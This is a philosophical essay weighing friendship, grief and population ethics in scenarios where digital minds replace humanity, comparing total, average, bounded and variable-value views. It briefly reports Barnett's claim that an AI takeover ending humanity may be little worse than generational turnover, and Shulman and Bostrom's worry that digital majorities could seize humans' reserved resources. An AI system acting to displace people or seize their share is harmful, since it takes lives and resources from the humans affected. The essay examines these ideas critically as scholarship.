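Someone who thinks a friendship has a good of its own, as Nebel's principle allows, can count that good without counting anything twice. But suppose the planner must cut off either Nora and Tomas or two hermits. The hermits' remaining years would be as good for them as the friends' would be for the friends, because the hermits get from books and mountains what the friends get from each other. If the friendship counts separately, the planner has a reason to let the hermits freeze. Most people would probably tell her to toss a coin. So either the friendship adds very little of its own, or it adds something that should not decide who lives.

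There is another possible loss. Nora wants Tomas to live for his own sake, not only so that she can have dinner with him. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Almost nobody would be indifferent to this, and he thinks people would be horrified even if the disaster killed only those they loved. People care what happens to their friends even when they won't be alive to suffer from it.

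If such wishes affect how well a life goes, Tomas's death is bad for Nora even if she dies a minute before him. This loss is separate from his 100 and from her missed dinners. But a planner who counted it would value Tomas above a hermit with as many years left to live, just because more people wish Tomas well. It seems to be a real loss to Nora but a bad basis for choosing whom to save.

### A village of a hundred people

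A hypothetical village of 100 people, each with 10 close bonds to other villagers, has 500 bonds, since each bond has two members. Suppose someone kills 50 of the villagers, chosen at random, to make room for digital minds. The chance that both members of a given bond die is 50/100 × 49/99, or just under 25%, so about 124 bonds end with both members dead. About 124 others survive. In the remaining 252 or so, one member is dead and the other is bereaved. On average, each survivor has lost about five of the ten people closest to them.

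If all 100 villagers die, all 500 bonds end and nobody grieves.

For *d* random deaths, the expected number of bonds that leave someone bereaved is 500 × 2*d*(100 − *d*)/(100 × 99). This number rises until half the village is dead and then falls. With 90 deaths it is about 91, the same as with 10. The survivors' grief might not follow this curve exactly, since losing nine of one's ten closest people may be more than nine times as bad as losing one, but it must fall to zero when the last villager dies. If the harm of broken bonds consisted in grief, a killer who had already killed fifty villagers would therefore have a reason to kill the rest.

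Ordinary life would look even worse by this measure. If the villagers all die in old age, at different times, nearly all 500 bonds end with one person mourning the other.

If everyone died together, that would be better in one respect, because grief is terrible and there would be none. Scheffler recognises the appeal of this. People would rather not lose their friends one by one and then die as well, and he calls the wish to combine all these losses with one's own death a matter of "the efficient organization of personal disaster". But he also finds that people take comfort in leaving someone behind who will remember them, because the future then seems like a party they had to leave early. If everyone dies, nobody has this comfort, and there is no grief only because nobody is left to feel anything.

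Counting the villagers' wishes for one another gives a more sensible result. Each villager has ten others who want them to live, so 50 deaths frustrate 500 wishes and 100 deaths frustrate 1,000, even if no one is left to notice. Grief is how survivors feel a loss, so killing them ends their grief but does not undo the loss.

So when some people survive, the killer wrongs them as well as the dead. When everyone dies, the 500 bonds are mostly part of what those hundred people lost. A hundred hermits with equally good lives ahead of them would lose about as much.

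### When no bond is cut short

In gradual replacement, all 500 bonds end naturally, but the villagers have no human children to form the next 500. Nobody loses these future bonds the way Nora loses Tomas, because the people who would have had them never exist.

The absence of future people can still hurt those who wanted them to exist. As Handfield reports in *A good exit*, Lenman thinks the dismay many people feel at the prospect of imminent extinction is much like that of people who had planned to have children and discover that they can't (*On becoming extinct*, 2002). Such people may grieve bitterly, though no child has died. A whole generation could be in the same position with its movements and enterprises, which need successors to continue.

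Some generation has to be the last, since the universe will not stay habitable forever. Lenman concludes that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference when humanity ends. He also rejects the idea that humanity could die young, because a species has no set stages of life to miss, as a child who dies does. Its "childhood" is only whatever part of its history turns out to have come early. Shiller cites Lenman's paper when he says that an earlier end to humanity is not bad in itself.

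Handfield accepts that some generation must suffer this misfortune but denies that the reasons cancel out. Whichever generation is last would benefit from having successors, so it has a reason to put off the end, at least as long as the new people's lives would not be wretched. If the new people become the last generation instead, they cannot complain that the delay made them worse off, because without it they would not have existed.

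Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring existing people suffering or death, and cause various psychological traumas. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. Contractualists hold, roughly, that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and people who never exist can't reject anything.

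Contractualism also discourages counting a bond twice, because only Nora and Tomas can object to losing their friendship. If gradual replacement harms nobody physically, contractualists can object only to psychological trauma. That objection is strong if the last humans are in despair but disappears if they are content, and it would be worrying if a planner could remove it by giving them a drug.

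### Depending on people who come later

Scheffler argues that people are responding to something besides their own distress. He uses "the afterlife" to mean other people's lives after one's own death, and thinks many activities would seem pointless without it. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, but world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. Universal infertility, as in P. D. James's novel, would seem a catastrophe to almost everyone, though it would differ from the present situation only in that certain strangers would never be born. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of these strangers matters more to people than their own survival or their loved ones' survival.

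Scheffler also has an answer to the planner with the drug. Suppose an all-powerful being offers to cure the last generation's despair, either by restoring future generations or by giving everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe there will be future generations. Scheffler expects people to think the drug a much worse cure. They want there to be successors, and believing there will be some is not enough.

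Friendship is one of his exceptions. He thinks it would keep much of its importance in an infertile world and might matter even more as a source of comfort. But friends also need to care about things outside the friendship. If Nora stoped seeing the point of the lantern festival and Tomas gave up on the council, they might have less to say to each other on Sundays. Replacement could damage a friendship this way without ending it.

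Scheffler admits that all this is speculation. A last generation might find plenty of worthwhile things to do that don't depend on the future. Its members could have good lives and still be right to regret that nobody would follow them.

Replacement by digital minds is a more complicated case, because someone would still exist after humans were gone. In a note, Scheffler imagines that a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly appears on Earth as humans are about to disappear. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what the new species was like and how its history was connected with ours. But he doubts that it would seem as good as human survival, or that it would give people what he calls a personalised relation to the future.

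Scheffler is doubtful about the new species, but his own account of that relation seems more favourable to digital minds. He says people have it when friends or groups they belong to will outlast them, and the friends need not be biological descendants. Lena learned the festival song from Nora and will miss her when she dies. Scheffler's doubt makes sense for strangers who arrive as the last humans are leaving, but much less for a neighbour of forty years.

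Handfield has a simple model that separates the two cases. The well-being of generation *i*, when there are *n* generations in all, is

*w*<sub>*i*</sub>(*n*) = *p*<sub>*i*</sub> + *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*n*).

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> stands for private goods, which a generation produces for itself, and *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*n*) for shared goods, which it gets when later generations carry on its projects. Handfield says shared goods depend on meaningful relationships between the generations. If distant aliens happened to produce the works we hope our descendants will produce, we would gain nothing. But the later generations don't have to belong to our species, as long as their culture continues ours.

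Suppose the last human generation has private goods worth 80 and could gain up to 20 more from shared goods. With no successors, or with digital strangers as successors, its total is 80. With digital successors who grew up in its culture and cared about its projects, its total might be close to 100.

### Children not had and the last generation's company

Some people want to raise a child, and a digital child who started out knowing little and needed them for years might satisfy that wish. Others want a pregnancy, or a child who looks like their family. If they give up having a human child to make way for digital minds, they lose a relationship that many parents value above all others.

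Shiller would not stop couples from having a human child, but that freedom is worth less, and could become hard to use, as fewer people use it. If a couple's baby would be the only one in town, she would grow up without human classmates, and they may decide against having her for her sake.

Letting humanity dwindle, as Shiller also suggests, would affect family life too. If every couple had exactly one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would fall to one in about 33 generations. No friendship would end early. But an only child whose parents were only children has no siblings, aunts, uncles or cousins, so this plan would deprive existing people of whole kinds of family bond long before humanity ended. If half the couples had two children and the other half had none, the population would fall just as fast, but children would still have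 siblings.

Scheffler considers the objection that people dread universal infertility for selfish reasons, because the youngest would have nobody to look after them in old age. He grants that this partly explains the dread, but he finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity calmly if someone promised them well-programmed caregiver robots.

Shiller argues that the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial progeny as well as each other. If the progeny are conscious and care about them, he seems right. The last woman alive could have digital friends she had known for sixty years and digital children who visited her every week. Many old people have outlived their peers and are not lonely, because they have younger friends and relatives.

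The last woman would still lack friends who had shared her experiences, just as the last veteran of a war may have a loving family but know nobody else who was there. Her friends could sympathise about her bad knees, but they would never have had knees themselves. She would also be far more alone than she knew if her companions only behaved as if they cared.

### Replacement and ordinary generational turnover

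Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its economic effects, compares replacement by AIs with what happens to every generation. Everyone now alive will die, their particular values will die with them, and people who do not yet exist will take over. Barnett considers this a major loss. But he does not find it obvious that, from an impartial point of view, a takeover by AIs would be much worse than one by future humans. He makes this comparison even for a case where AIs cause the extinction of everyone now living.

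Mogensen similarly begins from the fact that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference from extinction seems to be that other people will outlive them, and Mogensen asks why that should matter.

The comparison fails as a defence of killing, whatever the answer to that question. Tomas will die one day even if the planner does nothing, but this does not excuse her for killing him now. Forced replacement takes away years of life and friendship that people would have had under ordinary turnover.

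Ordinary generations also overlap. If the hundred villagers live to be eighty and die at a steady rate, one or two of them die each year. Those deaths end ten to twenty of the 500 bonds, while younger villagers form new ones. Two people who each live eighty years, with ten years of overlap, together span 150 years.

When Tomas, one of the older villagers, dies, his nephew does not inherit his friendship with Nora, with whom Tomas ate every Sunday for thirty years. But the nephew may know the stories, cook from the same recipes and feel that he ought to look in on her. An article in the New Statesman (2020) mentions activities whose value lies partly in transmitting wisdom and traditions, and much of that happens between old people and the young people who know them. If everyone dies at once, nobody who knew the old people is left to receive any of it.

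Critics of Barnett's comparison add that children share most of their parents' values because they share their genes and culture, and that the living have obligations to the next human generation which they have no right to hand over to machines. Barnett answers that actual AIs would not have arbitrary values, because human data would shape those values. That may help preserve values, but it does little to preserve bonds with people the AIs have never met.

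But the lives of digital minds can overlap with human lives too, as Lena's does with Nora's. If replacement is voluntary and slow enough to allow this overlap, Barnett's comparison seems roughly right about friendship. The comparison would not console someone who loves humanity and wants it to continue, or a couple who had hoped for human grandchildren.

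## Adding up friendship across populations

An observer who takes no side between humans and digital minds may still think friendships make a world better, whoever the friends are. To compare a human population with a digital one, she first has to decide how the value of many friendships combines.

### Counting friendships

If *N* people have *k* friends each, there are *Nk*/2 friendships, since each friendship has two members. Eight billion humans with five friends each therefore have 20 billion friendships.

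A planner who has counted what a friendship adds to each friend's life should not count that benefit again as part of the friendship's own value. But the friendship may also have some value beyond what it adds to the friends' lives.

G. E. Moore's theory of value allows for this. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that a whole can be worth much more or much less than its parts would be worth separately. He called such wholes organic. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little or no value, and consciousness by itself may have very little, but being conscious of a beautiful object is very good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005) expresses this as a sum. If the parts are worth *a* and *b* separately and combining them adds *c*, the total is *a* + *b* + *c*. Moore insisted that the parts keep their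 old values and that *c* belongs to the whole. Other philosophers hold that the parts themselves can become more valuable when they combine.

Both methods give the same total if the planner sticks to one of them. Suppose Nora's fondness for Tomas is worth 3, his fondness for her is worth 3, and the fact that it is mutual adds 2. The planner can count the extra 2 separately (3 + 3 + 2) or split it between the two friends (4 + 4), and the total is 8 either way. Writing 4 + 4 + 2 counts the extra value twice. This mistake doesn't affect comparisons between populations of friends, because it inflates their totals by the same proportion, but it does affect comparisons between friends and contented hermits, whose total it doesn't inflate.

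In a later chapter, *The Ideal*, Moore says that personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty include by far the greatest goods we can imagine. He thinks mutual affection is better than two separate good things, because each person really is what the other believes them to be. He imagines someone who eternally enjoys the company of admirable people who do not exist. He judges this greatly inferior to a universe where those people are real, partly because the person's beliefs are false. If Moore is right, a digital mind's devotion to an unconscious companion has much less than half the value of a friendship.

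Moore's picture of love is odd in other ways. According to the encyclopedia entry, his lovers only admire each other and never do anything for each other, and his view implies that they should move on whenever they meet someone slightly more admirable. But a better account of love could still hold that a friendship is worth more than its parts.

The idea that a friendship is an organic whole doesn't show that the friendships in a population form a further whole. Nora and Tomas are close to each other, but their friendship has no relation to one between two people in Peru whom they don't know. A planner can value each friendship as an organic whole and then add up those values. Moore seems to have had something like this in mind, since he held that people's duties exist so that there will be as much affection and enjoyment of beauty as possible. His principle of organic unities is also disputed.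 Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) describes summation as the simplest account of how the value of a life depends on the value of its days, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle altogether.

### Totals and averages

On additive views, the value of a population is the sum of the values that each part has independently of the rest. These views therefore satisfy separability, which requires that how two possible additions to the world compare never depends on what else the world contains. The best-known additive view, the total view, adds up everyone's well-being. *Population Ethics* explains that, on this view, it is good for happy people to exist and better for more of them to exist, other things being equal.

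Suppose that the resources that now support 8 billion humans could support 120 times as many digital minds, as in Shulman and Bostrom's energy illustration. If every human and digital mind has five friends within its own population, the humans have 20 billion friendships and the 960 billion digital minds have 2.4 trillion. Suppose also that each digital friendship is twice as deep as a human one. Depth has no unit, so "twice" is only an assumption that allows the calculation. If a human friendship has a depth of 1, multiplying the number of friendships by their depth gives 20 billion for the humans and 4.8 trillion for the digital minds. On the total view, the digital population is then better by 240 to 1.

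The total view also implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* describes this as allowing mass poverty to substitute for quality of life. Something similar happens with friendship. A vast population with 5 trillion acquaintanceships, each a hundredth as deep as Nora and Tomas's friendship, has an *F* of 50 billion. On the total view, it contains two and a half times as much good as 20 billion real friendships.

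The average view avoids this by comparing the amount of friendship per mind. Each human has five friendships of normal depth, for a score of 5, and each digital mind has five of double depth, for a score of 10. The ratio is only 2 to 1, and digital minds' low running costs no longer affect the comparison. But the average view also has the strange consequence that just six digital minds, all friends with one another at double depth, would be exactly as good as the 960 billion, because each would also score 10.

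A planner who can't decide between these views might give each some weight. Greaves and Ord show that one natural way of doing this, maximising expected moral value, favours the total view as the numbers grow, even if one thinks that view is probably false. Suppose digital friendships were half as deep as human ones. On the average view, the human population would then be twice as good as the digital one, while on the total view the digital population would still be 60 times as good as the human one. If both views give the human population a score of 1, a planner who is 90% confident in the average view and 10% confident in the total view should value the digital population at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 60, or 6.45. Less than 1% confidence in the total view would be enough to give the digital population the higher score.

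This result depends on giving the human population the same score on both views. A planner could instead scale the views so that the gap between the two populations is equally large on each. The view she finds more plausible would then determine which population she prefers. Forethought, a research group that studies how to improve the long-term future, lists several such methods in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) and reports no consensus about which is right.

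### One bound or two

Many people feel that more of a good thing eventually stops mattering much. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people. It observes that, by our ordinary intuitions, we should not give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% risk of extinction, however good that future would be. The total view implies that we should take the gamble if the better future is more than a thousand times as good. A bounded view can imply that we should always refuse it, because it puts a ceiling on how good things can get.

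For friendship, a simple bounded view is

*V* = 1 − exp(−*F*/20 billion).

The value *V* rises quickly at first and never goes above 1. The arbitrary figure of 20 billion determines how soon it levels off. The human population scores 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63. The digital population scores 1 − exp(−240), which is effectively 1, so its advantage shrinks from 240:1 to less than 1.6:1.

But the digital population still scores higher. Since *V* always rises with *F*, the bounded view ranks any two certain outcomes the same way as the total view. The bound matters when the planner has to take risks. Suppose she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the digital minds would be conscious, and that their friendships would be worth nothing if they were not. On the total view, full replacement has an expected score of 120, against 1 for keeping the humans. On the bounded view, full replacement scores 0.50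 and keeping the humans scores 0.63. An even split of resources scores 0.70, the average of 1.00 if the digital minds are conscious and 0.39 if they are not. So a single bound gives the planner a good reason to keep humans as insurance if she is uncertain, but no reason if she is sure that the digital minds would be real friends.

To get a reason that still holds under certainty, she could bound the value of human friendship and digital friendship separately, using the same formula, and add the results. An even split would then give 10 billion human friendships, worth 0.39, and 1.2 trillion digital ones, worth 1.00. The total, 1.39, is higher than the value of either population alone.

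| View | All human | All digital | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (humans = 1) | 1 | 240 | 120.5 |
| Average (humans = 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.99 |
| One bound | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate bounds | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.39 |

Digital minds are so efficient that they get close to their ceiling with under 3% of the resources. Giving humans the other 97% produces the highest score, 1.62, which is better than an even split. On the total view, the planner should give humans nothing. The facts about friendship are the same in both cases, so the separate bounds account for the entire difference.

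It is hard to say what would justify separate bounds for human and digital friendship. A planner who may use them could also set separate bounds for childhood friends and colleagues, or for friends who sing together and friends who fish together. Suppose she divides each population's friendships into 240 equal kinds and gives each kind its own bound. The human population then scores about 1 and the digital population about 152. As the divisions become finer, the ratio approaches 240 to 1, the same ratio the total view gives. Separate bounds therefore protect humans only if she separates human from digital friendship and makes few other divisions.

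She might say that human friendship is different because human friends age together and know that they will die. But designers could make mortal digital minds, who could supply this kind of friendship with fewer resources. If only biological humans can supply it, the separate bound seems to rest on a belief that humanity is valuable, and friendship adds little to the case. A mixed world has an advantage that is harder to reproduce, because Nora and Lena can be friends only there. If friendships between humans and digital minds are a distinct and valuable kind, neither population could supply them alone.

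### Population size and variety

In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) argued that adding people matters more when there are few than when there are many. On views like this, called variable-value views, the value of a population behaves like a total when the population is small and like an average when it is large. Grill (2015) notes that Hurka opens the paper by observing that Leibniz, Kant and Aquinas all seem to have cared about preserving species.

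One could get this behaviour by multiplying the average amount of friendship by 1 − exp(−*N*/8 billion). This formula is an illustration, not Hurka's. It gives the humans 5 × 0.63, or 3.2, and the digital minds 10, so the digital minds score a little over three times as high. Doubling the human population to 16 billion would raise its score by 37%, but doubling a population of 80 billion would add almost nothing. On this view, the loss from humanity dwindling to a few thousand people is therefore much larger than the gain from adding hundreds of billions of extra digital minds. But humans and digital minds both count towards the size of the population, so the view gives no reason to keep humans once digital minds are plentiful.

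Critics have argued that theories of this kind, like the average view, fail because they imply that adding people with good lives can make things worse. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, replied that some compromises between total and average views escape the objection. Spears and Stefánsson (2024) raise a different problem. They assume only that adding good lives is better in some very weak cases, and combine this with plausible estimates of how many people ever live and how well. On these assumptions, two leading variable-value views become nearly the same as the total view. Roughly, if one more good life still adds value after so many billions, the value of extra lives must be falling very slowly.

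Variety is a more direct reason to keep humans. A thousand copied pairs of friends would all have the same jokes and the same quarrels, and a world of such pairs seems to lack something. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* suggests that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a world of happy, free clones could be far from ideal. Suppose we score the amount, depth and variety of friendship from 0 to 1. A world that scores 1, 1 and 0.1 has the same average as one that scores 0.7 on all three. But if we multiply the scores, the uniform world gets 0.1 and the more varied one gets about 0.34.

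Still, the thousandth of many similar pairs of friends enjoy their jokes as much as the first. Suppose a planner could save either a retired boxer and his friend, a nun, or a pair of friends much like thousands of others, but not both pairs. If she saved the boxer and the nun for the sake of variety, the ordinary pair could fairly complain that resembling others did not make their lives expendable. Variety seems a better reason when she is deciding whom to create.

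Shiller treats the loss of variety as one of the main objections to replacing humanity. He agrees that something of value would be lost if people destroyed the natural environment and used all of Earth's resources to make as many identical artificial creatures as possible. But he argues that keeping a large human population would probably reduce diversity overall. Humans share a physiology and psychology and have similar goals and interests, whereas designers could give artificial creatures a far greater range of forms. He responds to the suggestion that natural diversity matters more by pointing out that humans have done enormous damage to other species, while artificial creatures could live well on part of the Earth and leave the rest to nature.

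This is a strong reply to anyone who cares about variety in general, but designers would have to choose variety, which human friendships have without anybody planning it. A firm that wanted reliable workers might instead fill its servers with copies of the most reliable one.

Finally, Shiller says his proposal could allow a token number of humans to live in small communities. Citing Hurka's paper, he argues that if preserving a species is valuable in itself, it probably doesn't matter whether more than a token number survive. That may be right about the species, but it is less plausible about human friendship, which varies with place and custom. A single village of 10,000 people with five friends each would have 25,000 friendships, but probably only one dialect and one lantern festival. Many villages would preserve more of this variety, with very little loss to the digital minds.

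The young people in the last village of token humans might prefer digital neighbours and digital children. A planner could then preserve the variety only by pressing them to have babies they did not want. Zookeepers do something similar with pandas, which Shiller mentions as another species worth preserving, but treating people this way would be terrible.

### Distant and past lives

Average, bounded and variable-value views are all holistic, because what one friendship adds depends on what else exists. Philosophers call the main objection to them the Egyptology objection. Suppose archaeologists discover that the ancient Egyptians had ten close friends each. On the average view, this makes it worse to add people with five, since they would now lower the average across history. But almost everyone thinks that ancient Egypt has nothing to do with whether Nora's neighbours should have a child.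 One can make the same objection about friendly aliens in another galaxy.

Grill replies in *Sum of Averages* (2023) by averaging within each generation and then adding up the averages. Long-dead Egyptians then can't affect the average for people born today. But *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023) objects that other irrelevant lives still can, and that the method can rank an outcome higher even though everyone is worse off in it. For example, suppose Ann and Bob belong to one generation and Cal to the next, and friendship adds 10 to Ann's life, 4 to Bob's and 2 to Cal's. The averages are 7 and 2, which sum to 9. Now suppose Bob had been born a generation later and friendship added 1 less to each life. Ann's generation would average 9 and the next would average 2, for a sum of 11.

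Digital minds make Grill's method even harder to apply. If an operator makes a new batch of very short-lived minds every morning, each batch might count as a generation, and a year would then add 365 averages to the sum.

A holist could instead ignore the rest of the universe and bound only the difference that humanity and its successors make. *No Easy Eutopia* compares this to caring about what happens in one's own bubble, however many other bubbles are in the ocean. The past is inside the bubble, so the Egyptians would still matter. Forethought also points out that such views violate stochastic dominance, because they can reject an option even when it gives the world at least as high a chance as the alternative of reaching any given level of total goodness.

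The best reply may be to accept some dependence on distant lives. Whether Nora has a strong reason to teach her dialect to Lena depends on how many other people speak it, including people she has never met. This is not absurd, because a dialect's survival is a fact about all its speakers. Variety works in a similar way. But this reply does much less for the average view, or for a bound on friendship in general, because two lonely people do not need a friend any less if there were many friends in Egypt.

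Even if holists can tolerate the objection, their views may end up close to additive ones. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that when there are enough lives that our choices do not affect, many non-additive views, including the average view, come to agree with some additive view. Suppose the universe already contains an enormous number of minds averaging 4 units of friendship each. Adding 8 billion humans with 5 each raises the average by a tiny amount, in proportion to 8 × (5 − 4), or 8. Adding 960 billion digital minds with 10 each raises it in proportion to 960 × (10 − 4), or 5,760. The digital population's advantage, which was 2 to 1, becomes 720 to 1.

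Whether a bounded view changes in the same way depends on its formula. With the exponential formula, friendships elsewhere reduce the value each population adds by the same factor, so the ratio of 1.00 to 0.63 stays the same. A view that levels off more gradually, such as *F*/(*F* + 20 billion), gives the digital population an advantage of about 2 to 1 if nobody else exists. If there are a thousand trillion friendships elsewhere, the advantage rises to about 239 to 1.

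### Whether the value of the future is bounded

This result matters to a recent debate about how to value the long-term future. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) summarises the argument of *No Easy Eutopia* that a nearly ideal future is a small target. If value is linear, growing in proportion to the resources people use well, a wonderful civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what might be possible, because that many galaxies are within reach. To come close to the ideal, a civilisation would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the best way.

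Someone who wants to replace humans with digital friends may not welcome a linear view, because it makes friendship worth having only if nothing else produces more value from the same resources. If solitary bliss or some unknown good produced more, the digital friends would have to be replaced too. *No Easy Eutopia* speculates that the best possible friendships could be vastly better than any we know, which would help friendship compete with other goods. But *Beyond Existential Risk* admits that objective list theories offer very little guidance on how much better the best goods of this kind could be.

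Forethought thinks that most bounded views, which put a ceiling on value, are demanding too. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, then anything humanity does is a small change to the total, and value is roughly linear over small changes. If it applies only to humanity's contribution, the view has to say how to combine good things with bad ones. Suppose it sets a separate ceiling for each. If one star system full of flourishing is enough to get halfway to the ceiling on good, then one full of misery is enough to get halfway to the ceiling on bad. A civilisation spread over all 10<sup>22</sup> reachable stars could then lose half of its possible value by devoting one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources to misery.

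The same problem can arise for friendship. Suppose one human friendship in a hundred is abusive, but only one digital friendship in ten thousand. That makes 200 million abusive friendships among the humans and 240 million among the digital minds. If each additional good friendship adds less value than the last, but every abusive one counts in full, the digital population may still be worse overall despite its much lower rate of abuse. Forethought finds it very implausible that there is a limit to how bad things can get, since a hellish world ten times as large seems about ten times as bad.

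*The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) considers using a non-linear measure of value to avoid absurd results when comparing risky futures, but does not endorse it. Writers at Forethought agree that a ceiling on value is intuitive, but find bounded views of the future unpromising on the whole. Their objections weaken the case for a precise limit on the value of friendship, but don't make the repugnant conclusion more attractive.

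### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom's policy of giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans appeals to people who can't settle these disputes. Shulman and Bostrom recommend making such a compromise more likely, and giving everything to either group less likely, partly to hedge against moral error and partly to respect people's different values. They also mention bargaining and political realism.

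How good the compromise would be for humans depends on how much the economy grows. At the present level of resources per person, 0.01% of today's resources would support only 800,000 people. If digital minds made the world 10,000 times richer, the same share would support 8 billion people with 20 billion friendships. A planner who put separate bounds on human and digital friendship would then score the compromise at 1.63 and full replacement at 1.00. Without any growth, the compromise would score barely more than full replacement, so she would want to wait for the growth or give humans a larger share in the meantime.

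Shulman and Bostrom think such a division would be hard to maintain, because once digital minds greatly outnumber humans, they could take back the last 0.01%. One option they suggest is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and will design their successors to do the same. They compare this with the protection societies already give expensive minorities, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they also ask whether it is acceptable to engineer minds to agree. Digital minds with human friends would have their own reason to keep the agreement, so nobody would need to engineer one.
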